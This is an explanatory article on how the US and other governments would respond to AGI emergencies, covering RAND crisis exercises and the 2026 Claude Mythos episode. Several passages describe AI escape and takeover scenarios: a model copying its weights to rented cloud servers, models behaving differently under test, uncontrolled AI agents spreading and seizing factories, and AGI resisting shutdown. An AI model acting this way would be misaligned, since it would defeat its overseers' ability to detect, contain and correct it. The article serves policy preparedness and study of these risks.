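# Government technical expertise on AI and the limits of national security institutions in responding to AGI

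## What an AI crisis asks of a government

Government preparedness for advanced AI is the knowledge, staff, legal powers and plans that officials would use to respond to an emergency caused or worsened by an AI system. The subject entered national security debate in the mid-2020s, when leading companies in the United States and China were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In March 2025, Jim Mitre asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers "at the touch of a button", each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

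Mitre heads the work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to the US government. The question is difficult partly because a company has only announced a product and nothing has gone wrong yet. But a model that could do the work of a million expert programmers could look for flaws in other people's software faster than anyone could repair them, and Mitre expected it to upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Officials would have to judge whether the company's claim was true, how soon a rival might match the model, and whether they had any power to intervene.

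The programmers illustrate one of five hard problems that Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, think AGI poses for national security. It might suddenly yield a decisive weapon, such as a cyber strike so thorough that the victim could not retaliate. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it best. It could help non-experts make a dangerous weapon. It might act as an independent party in world affairs and, at the extreme, resist attempts to turn it off. And the race to build it could start a conflict before anyone had it, because states act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve. In a talk that the research firm NSI (2025) summarised, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems can aggravate another. For example, hiding a powerful model protects it from thieves but also leaves a rival guessing about a first strike.

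### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ, which matters once a law or plan depends on the term. Mitre's covers human-level or better intelligence across "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". The defence news site DefenseScoop, in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), uses a stricter definition from IBM, which requires a system to match or exceed people on any task. A model could meet Mitre's definition for years while still failing IBM's on a handful of tasks, so an emergency plan that took effect "at AGI" could start years later under IBM's definition. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on rehearsed AI emergencies, notes that other definitions depend on how quickly a system could move beyond human ability.

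A provision of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to make policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to report by 31 January 2027 (reproduced in AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). It defines AI but not AGI. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, calls AGI an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold". If that is right, officials would do better to base their plans on what a system can do, such as find software flaws or copy itself, than on whether it counts as AGI.

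A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has the advantage of not requiring a definition of intelligence, though the models it covers change with every major release.

An AI crisis is an emergency that an advanced AI system causes or makes worse, and that requires a government to act within hours to weeks. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, gives the examples of a financial system failure, the misuse of autonomous weapons and loss of control over an AI system. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses a narrower definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counting only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

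Official US vocabulary is narrow in a different way. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June directive on AI in national security, "AI incident response" covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. This describes a military system that breaks down, but it is an awkward fit for a commercial model that works extremely well and harms someone else.

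AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to question a technical claim and see what it implies for a decision. It does not require knowing how to build a model. An AI-literate official who heard the announcement in Mitre's question would ask which programming tasks the company had used to measure "top 1 percent", how much computing power a million copies would need, and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum so that staff across the security agencies "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier".

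### How national security work is divided

In the United States, the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign, military and intelligence policy for the president, would handle such an emergency. Congress created it in 1947, and the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) set out its form under the second Trump administration. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence, the treasury and energy, and the attorney general. Below it, the Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials led by the National Security Advisor, prepares options for the president. It can settle lesser matters if every voting member agrees or abstains, and it refers disputes upwards. Deputies and assistant secretaries do the groundwork in separate committees. Harvard's Belfer Center describes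 a vertical system in which, in theory, options flow up to the president and decisions flow down to the agencies.

Those agencies divide the work by kind of threat. Intelligence agencies collect and interpret information, chiefly about foreign states and groups. The armed forces deter and fight wars, while the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security deal with dangers inside the country. The director of national intelligence, the CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, attend the NSC and the Principals Committee as non-voting advisers. The secretary of commerce, whose department runs the government's centre for testing AI models, is not on the list of NSC members or the lists of regular attendees. The National Security Advisor may invite any senior official, but someone would have to think of including the secretary during an emergency.

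This machinery is suited to threats from a foreign adversary, whose leaders spies can watch and diplomats can threaten. It depends on the state owning the weapons, or at least being able to count a rival's, as it counts missile silos by satellite. It also depends on the important secrets belonging to the state, so that a classified briefing contains the best knowledge available to anyone. A frontier model meets none of these conditions well. Its maker may be an American company with no hostile intent, anyone with access can copy the model file, and the company's engineers know the model best.

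Recent policy still reflects the older assumptions. NSPM-11 directs the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, while for American companies it provides for partnerships with "willing" firms. There are sound reasons for this difference, since US law limits what intelligence agencies may do at home. But the agencies best equipped to discover hidden facts therefore have less authority to look in the United States, where most frontier models are made, than abroad.

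### The six steps of a response

In an AI crisis, a government has to detect the problem, attribute it, assess it, decide what to do, act, and inform the public. Gruetzemacher uses a shorter sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, which follows the standard cycle for computer security incidents. The longer list is useful here because different people have the knowledge needed for each step.

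| Step | Technical knowledge it needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | What the model's normal behaviour looks like, in tests and in computer logs | The developer, and the companies that run data centres and networks |
| Attribute | How to tell the traces of a human intruder from those of an AI system | Intelligence and police agencies for human attackers, AI companies for models |
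| Assess | What the model can do and which safeguards still work | The developer, with some government and independent testers |
| Decide | Which measures would work, what they would break and how reliable the advice is | Technical advisers and outside specialists, seldom the officials who decide |
| Act | How to cut off computers, accounts or networks without doing greater damage | Cloud, network and power companies |
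| Inform the public | What people should do, and which details would help an attacker | Emergency agencies, with facts from the companies |

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run it. To see how the steps work, suppose that a frontier model, working as a software agent inside its developer's systems, copies its weights to computers rented from a cloud company and starts running there. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which a developer's safety staff fear almost exactly this.

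The first sign would probably be an unusually large transfer out of the developer's network, or a rental account whose activity did not match its supposed owner. Government officials would see neither. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection depends on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently when tested. Employees might notice a problem but not report it. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the worried staff do not know whom in government to contact. A report that did reach officials might not seem urgent. On the five-level warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an isolated incident in real use is level 2, while concealment and measurable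 harm are signs of level 4. The copied model's level therefore depends on whether it hid the transfer, which investigators may not know on the first day.

They would also have to find out who moved the file. A foreign intelligence service could have stolen it, an employee could have leaked it, or the model could have sent it unprompted, and each might leave the same valid password and paid bill as evidence. Theft by a foreign state calls for diplomacy or retaliation, but neither has any effect on a model that acted on its own. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's crisis exercises favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

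To assess the danger, testers would need an identical copy of the escaped model and the results of the developer's earlier tests. They would want to know whether the model can get money to rent more computers, break into other computers, or improve itself. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an executive order of June 2026 calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. Government testers might already know the escaped model if it was one of these, but they might never have seen it if the developer was still using it only internally.

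The Principals Committee would then have to choose among measures of increasing severity. For an AI system that works against its operators, Gruetzemacher's lowest class of measures consists of closer monitoring and targeted isolation. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and the highest extends to cutting electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. Closing the account might be enough to stop a single copy in one data centre. If copies were running in several countries, officials would have to weigh the certain harm of a shutdown against the uncertain, perhaps larger, harm of waiting. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, observes that although California, New York and the European Union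 require companies to report AI incidents, no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Companies would take most of the action. The cloud provider would close the accounts, and other providers would search their machines for the same file. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. He warns that anyone who lifts containment before neutralisation is complete will have to start again, since dormant copies may survive on scattered devices. Delay is also dangerous, because containment may fail once a system controls substantial resources. But a provider that wiped the rented machines within minutes could destroy evidence of who, or what, put the model there.

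The public might hear of all this before the government was ready to speak. An employee or a customer could break the news, and in Mitre's question the company's own announcement starts the emergency. Officials would have to tell people whether to do anything, such as prepare for an outage, and how sure the government was of its account. In the first days, they might have to admit that nobody yet knew whether the model had acted alone. A confident but wrong statement would be hard to retract, especially if it blamed a foreign state.

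### The contrast with nuclear technology

The comparison officials often draw between advanced AI and nuclear weapons is misleading about who holds the expertise, and the Modern War Institute at West Point has questioned its usefulness. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on private industry. Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, writes that President Roosevelt knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the job and enlisted companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide. But the companies worked under federal supervision towards a goal the government had set, and the state owned the product and its secrets. The Department of Energy still uses the same basic model at its 17 national laboratories.

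AI companies decide for themselves what to build, and they sell it to the public. In 2023, firms worldwide built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to a count in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share at over 90 percent and reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. A president facing a nuclear emergency can call on weapons scientists at the government's own laboratories, but in an AI emergency many of the comparable experts would work for the company whose model was in question.

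The comparison is more helpful for hardware. Large models need data centres and electricity, which are physical things that a state could in principle find and switch off, much as inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant. But the state would have to know where to look, and The Future Society reports that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

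### Three limits on the government's response

Knowledge of AI is uneven within government. Some civil servants test frontier models as their job, while a cabinet secretary may join the Principals Committee without ever having had to question a technical claim about one. In a video published with the testimony, Mitre urged people in the national security community to "really understand what's happening with the technology", because the government is not developing it.

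Responsibility for AI is scattered across the government. NSPM-11 is addressed to 15 senior officials, but the secretary of commerce is not among them, although the Commerce Department manages the government's voluntary reviews of new models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). In October 2026, President Trump brought the administration's AI work together under the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence and named after the administration's official term for all AI. Its first official meeting began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, and did not cover new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

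The government also depends on outsiders for both information and action, and much of their help is voluntary. The developer of a runaway model would know more about it than anyone else, but would also have the most to lose by giving a full and early account of what had happened.

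## What officials lacked in rehearsed AGI crises

Since about late 2024, RAND has been running exercises called "Day After AGI", in which groups that include current and former US officials rehearse AI emergencies. RAND wants to find out what a president's advisers would need but lack. Players in the security scenarios had trouble checking technical claims about AI systems and working out who was behind an attack. They also wanted plans that, as far as they knew, nobody had written.

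### How the exercises work

RAND researchers used the "Day After" format in studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it to computers. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States, with Saudi Arabia under threat. The researchers ran it six times between January and June 1995 and refined it as they went.

The AGI version takes two hours, and its 10 to 16 players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players formed the Principals Committee and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each player defended the interests of an assigned department but did not have to imitate its real head. An expert briefed the group on the crisis and answered questions. The group then discussed its aims, the options its fictional staff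 had drawn up, and what to recommend to the president.

In the second turn the scenario advances, usually for the worse, and the group repeats the same steps with new facts. Afterwards the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done beforehand, which RAND calls backcasting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and the weak points of computer systems are much as they are today, except where the briefing differs.

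Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later sort it into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgement that the group's advice depended on, such as who had carried out an attack. A capability is something the group wished the government had, such as a team that could examine an AI model quickly. A playbook is a plan written beforehand for who does what in a given kind of emergency. Note-takers listen for needs that players imply as well as those they state, so the published lists partly reflect the analysts' interpretation.

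By October 2025, RAND had run the exercises 52 times with nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, which works out at 13 or 14 people per run. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the AI industry has started preparing for its own worst cases, including a public revolt.

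### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States that hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, systems are disrupted across the country, and similar attacks are happening around the world, according to a fictional intelligence assessment. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to advise the president on whom to suspect, whether to use military force against a suspected state, and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

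A week later in the story, the committee learns that the attackers are AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

In the first turn, every group debated who was responsible, because each suspect called for a different response. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and would have responded forcefully and tried to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players might have wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

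The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for this kind of help. A wrong guess about the attacker would also be hard to undo. If the United States sent warships and then learned that the attacker was an AI, Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe the new explanation or to share information about their own networks. Sharing details of US defences with China would make the next attack easier if China turned out to be the attacker.

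Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre would also cut off its ordinary customers, but players grew more willing to accept disruption when they did not know whether another attack was coming.

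The players also named many things they would have needed. The number of runs in which a need came up is a rough measure of how widely players shared it.

| What players wanted | What it was for | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks | Choosing between confronting China and working with it | Four |
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure | Stopping the spread without switching everything off | Four |
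| Means of attacking the rogue agents | Destroying or isolating them | Four |
| Backups for services such as finance, food and health care | Restarting services that the agents had compromised | Four |
| Plans for rapid international cooperation | Acting across borders, including with China | Four |
| AI tools for cyberdefence | Keeping up with AI-enabled attackers | Four |
| A plan for informing the public | Preventing panic and telling people how to help | Two |
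| Communications that the agents could not compromise | Coordinating with companies and allies | One |

The last row covers only one run, but it is more worrying than that suggests. Players in all four runs recommended measures that would require large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one group is recorded as pointing out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by then.

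Players wanted fast analysis of AI models. They wanted to capture and study a copy of the attacking system to find out how dangerous it was and how to counter it. They also wanted to trace it to an origin or an owner and learn whether somebody had released it deliberately or by accident. They were unsure who should do this work. Some thought the government should build its own team, while others preferred an arrangement for calling on AI companies quickly, since most of the relevant talent works there. Either kind of team would need data from the owners of the affected networks about what the agents were doing.

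Players could not answer all the practical questions that a targeted shutdown raised. They doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and they did not know which machines were most at risk. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. This list is a poor guide to what to unplug because a sector such as energy contains thousands of separate facilities. Players asked for something more detailed. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

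Some players suggested building physical off switches into products such as cars and factory robots, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Two groups discussed what this would mean for security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government disable these machines in an emergency could be misused at other times, and an attacker might find a way to operate it. Players also asked for estimates of the economic and social harm their own emergency measures would cause.

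The players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They had no rules of engagement for such an opponent, and they did not understand its motives, so they could not tell whether negotiation was possible. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others warned that civilians could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had by the second turn, and concluded that most of the useful work would have to be done before the crisis.

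### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which nothing has yet gone wrong. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims amounts to AGI.

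Players had to judge whether each of two claims was credible. China's schedule implied that AGI was achievable in a year, and the company said it had already achieved AGI. The company was asking for help, so it had an obvious interest in being believed.

The players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Nobody in the room could check the claim used to justify these large favours.

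How urgently players wanted to act depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. If AGI only means matching people at intellectual tasks, the company that builds it still needs chips and electricity to run many copies, and armies and businesses need time to put the system to use. Officials might then have months or longer to test the company's claim, consult Congress and talk to allies. An official who defines AGI by how quickly a system could move beyond human ability may think the government has only days or weeks to make the important decisions.

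Players who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues say would require "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. These players had the most reason to want the company's claim checked, but they also believed they had the least time to check it, and a hurried government would probably skip a technical review.

Alternatively, a player who already favoured bold action could have adopted a definition that justified it, and a two-hour discussion is unlikely to reveal whether the preference or the definition came first. In either case, committee members who use the same word for different things could spend a meeting arguing about how fast to act without noticing why they disagree.

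Players also disagreed about the main danger. Some worried most about falling behind China and wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Others were more concerned about the safety of the technology and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Most of the dispute depended on whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, since a short-lived lead would hardly be worth a more dangerous relationship with a nuclear power. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last.

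### Viral Uplift and the economic scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the best-attended of the published security exercises, with ten runs and 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

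Participants disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. If AI mainly helps groups that already have trained biologists and a laboratory, intelligence agencies can watch a limited number of suspects. If it lets people without such training make a weapon, there are too many potential suspects to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. But restrictions would also affect researchers and companies that use the models legitimately, and participants saw a tension between security and progress in science and commerce.

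Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning of outbreaks, public health measures that require no special knowledge of AI and would help against a natural virus too. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players needed to understand the AI system itself because it was still active and still the source of the danger. Once a virus is spreading, doctors can treat patients without knowing which model helped design it, although investigators would still want to know so they could prevent the next one.

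The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, held an exercise on AI and biology for senior international figures at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. In its report on the exercise, NTI (2025) argues that existing arms control bodies such as the Biological Weapons Convention lack the capabilities and agility to manage biological risks from AI. This suggests that no single government could fill the gap by hiring more experts.

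*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines observations from 26 games about economic disruption caused by AI. Participants considered what a government would need when economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control might all collapse. Smith and colleagues and Girven had both promised a synthesis of results across RAND's scenarios. Sytsma's report, published in November 2026, is a step towards one, but it covers only the two economic scenarios, so it does not settle which needs recur in crises as different as a cyberattack, a pandemic and a race with China.

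### Exercises in Europe and Canada

Officials outside the United States had some of the same problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Canadian research institute Mila helped develop them. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

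In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The second turn introduced an equally capable competing model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government lost its leverage because restricting FlowGPT would now send the criminals to the competitor.

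The officials had no agreed threshold at which a series of AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not decide what to protect first, because no agency had assessed how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were. Their only assessment of the model's risks came from the developer, and it was voluntary and possibly biased. They wanted an independent technical team, and they saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get developers to disclose more.

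Participants also debated whether to share information about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Formal negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and participants wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

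Canada's exercise looked further ahead, to 2030. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios the group considered. The organisers built them from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier of AI capability.

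In the mildest scenario, AI stalls at roughly today's level but becomes easier to control, and the main concern is misuse. In the next, advanced systems short of AGI mostly obey their users, but people gradually lose their role in decision-making. The other three involve AI far beyond human ability. Several rivals might each control such a system and end up in an extremely fast war, a single actor might control one and impose a global tyranny, or the AI might be beyond anyone's control.

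The Ottawa participants did not have to choose a response under time pressure, so their discussion gives less information about crisis management than RAND's games do, but it does show how the problem looks from a middle power. The most advanced AI companies are mostly American or Chinese. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that avoiding the worst global risks will probably require cooperation between all the governments with jurisdiction over those companies. They recommend that, where the leading powers are unwilling to cooperate, other governments build the foundations of agreements that the leading powers could join later.

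Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report includes a recommendation that nobody develop AGI, or anything more capable, until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the global risk tolerable. This goes well beyond the understanding with China that some players favoured in Two Moonshots. Cass-Beggs and da Mota attribute this and other proposals to workshop participants, but the Canadian officials in the room may not have agreed, because the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or their organisations.

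### How much the exercises prove

By the report's count, current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 player places in Robot Insurgency, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
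| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials played in the last run, which had no analysts, while the third run had one official and nine junior analysts. So when Smith and colleagues write that players in all four runs wanted something, they are describing very different groups. The groups' agreement is mildly reassuring, since officials and analysts independently noticed the same gaps, but it is weaker evidence about how a real Principals Committee would behave.

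RAND also selected officials partly for their interest in AI, and it took recommendations from people it had already invited. A real committee would probably include members who knew less, so it may need more basic explanation than the games suggest. However, some of the players' uncertainty about vulnerable infrastructure may have come from the absence of people who work on it every day. Smith and colleagues say that participants came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of state, the treasury and commerce, but do not mention Homeland Security.

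The way an exercise is scripted also affects its results. In Robot Insurgency, RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players' request for better attribution is unsurprising. In the second-turn briefing, RAND told them that AI agents were responsible. The exercise cannot show whether real investigators would reach that conclusion in a week, or whether a president would believe them. The players' choices also had little effect on what happened next, because RAND had already written the second turn.

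In *Red Kraken*, a war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, an AI agent played China and adapted to the American side's decisions. It first disrupted the contractors that move military supplies. When the American players kept trying to defend a broad range of targets, it attacked logistics software they had left undefended, including the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Such a game can expose a bad decision by making players deal with its consequences, though the results depend on how realistically the agent imitates China.

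RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work from its operating income and from gifts by donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, but the choice of scenario deserves as much attention as the findings. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to emphasise loss of control because the possible damage is so large, even though it is unclear how such an event would unfold. That is a reasonable basis for choosing what to rehearse, but the number of rehearsals is not evidence of how likely the event is.

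The games are most convincing where a reader can check the reasoning without relying on the players' judgement. Mobilising against China would conflict with asking for its help whoever played, and coordinating a response over compromised networks would still be a problem. But the players' belief that the government is poor at shutting down machines is an informed opinion, and confirming it would require examining the government's legal powers, its arrangements with companies and the machines themselves.

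The games also do not show that the capabilities players asked for would have helped. They had no control group, so they did not compare how similar groups handled the same crisis with and without, for example, a team that could analyse the attacking model within a day. If both groups gave the president much the same advice, the team would be less valuable than players supposed. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between the four runs, which makes them harder to compare. Smith and colleagues proposed running Robot Insurgency again with some players given rapid analysis and attribution, or better-protected infrastructure, to find out which would make a difference.

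## How the US government responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

In spring 2026, officials in Washington had to respond to a real AI model that its maker said was dangerous. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had built Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. The company warned the government before it told the public. The situation was milder than RAND's scenarios because nobody had attacked the country, but officials still had to judge the company's claims, decide who should have the model and settle which part of the government was in charge.

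### Warnings before the announcement

By late March, Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fortune had already obtained an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic said Mythos was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities.

About a week before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, lists the participants as the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The security companies could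 have challenged Anthropic's account, though they also sell protection against such attacks. No government specialist is on the list, but staff may have prepared the questions.

Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before similar models became common.

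On the same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and took precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which made it easier to gather them at short notice. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. His bank was the only one Bloomberg named among the companies with access to Mythos, so as far as is known, the other banks had to prepare for the model without being able to try it.

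Three days later, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Most accounts describe the delay as Anthropic's own decision, although Hassett's statement makes it sound like the government's. Officials had no licensing power over the release, and most of what they knew about the model came from the company.

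### Briefings without access

Anthropic also briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of banks, power plants and other essential services, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Commerce Department's testing centre. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company had told the administration about Mythos. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

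But two weeks after the announcement, CISA still did not have the model, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was using it, and the Commerce testing centre was reportedly testing it. A briefing covers what the company has found, but access to the model would have let CISA's staff look for flaws in the systems they help protect. CISA did not get access until June, according to Defense One (2026).

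CISA was poorly equipped to press for more. It had lost over a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil explained the delay. Jake Braun, a former deputy national cyber director, argued in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that meetings with industry achieve little unless agencies such as CISA have the staff to turn them into policy.

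The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not allow the military "all lawful uses" of its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had insisted on limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products, though that instruction was on hold during the court case. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos despite the dispute.

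On 17 April, ten days after the model's announcement, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The White House called it an "introductory meeting". In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), a Trump adviser said Wiles was supposed to hear Amodei out, work out which claims were nonsense and plan what to do next. Wiles is a political strategist, so this was a hard assignment without technical help.

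Government testers eventually produced their own evidence. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had described Mythos breaking within hours into almost all the classified systems it was tried on. No agency had publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If Warner's account is right, the NSA learned something about the government's networks that Anthropic could not have told it.

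The administration also began to influence who else got access to the model. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. The officials cited security, and one source feared that the extra users would take up computing power the government needed for its own use.

### Why the Treasury moved to the front

The Treasury had played little part in AI policy before Mythos. Bessent's worry began with the security of the financial system, which is the Treasury's usual responsibility. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had warned that advanced models could leave essential infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. The banks may not have known much about Mythos, but they understood the consequences of a halt in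 payments. Fedwire, one of the Federal Reserve's systems, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic.

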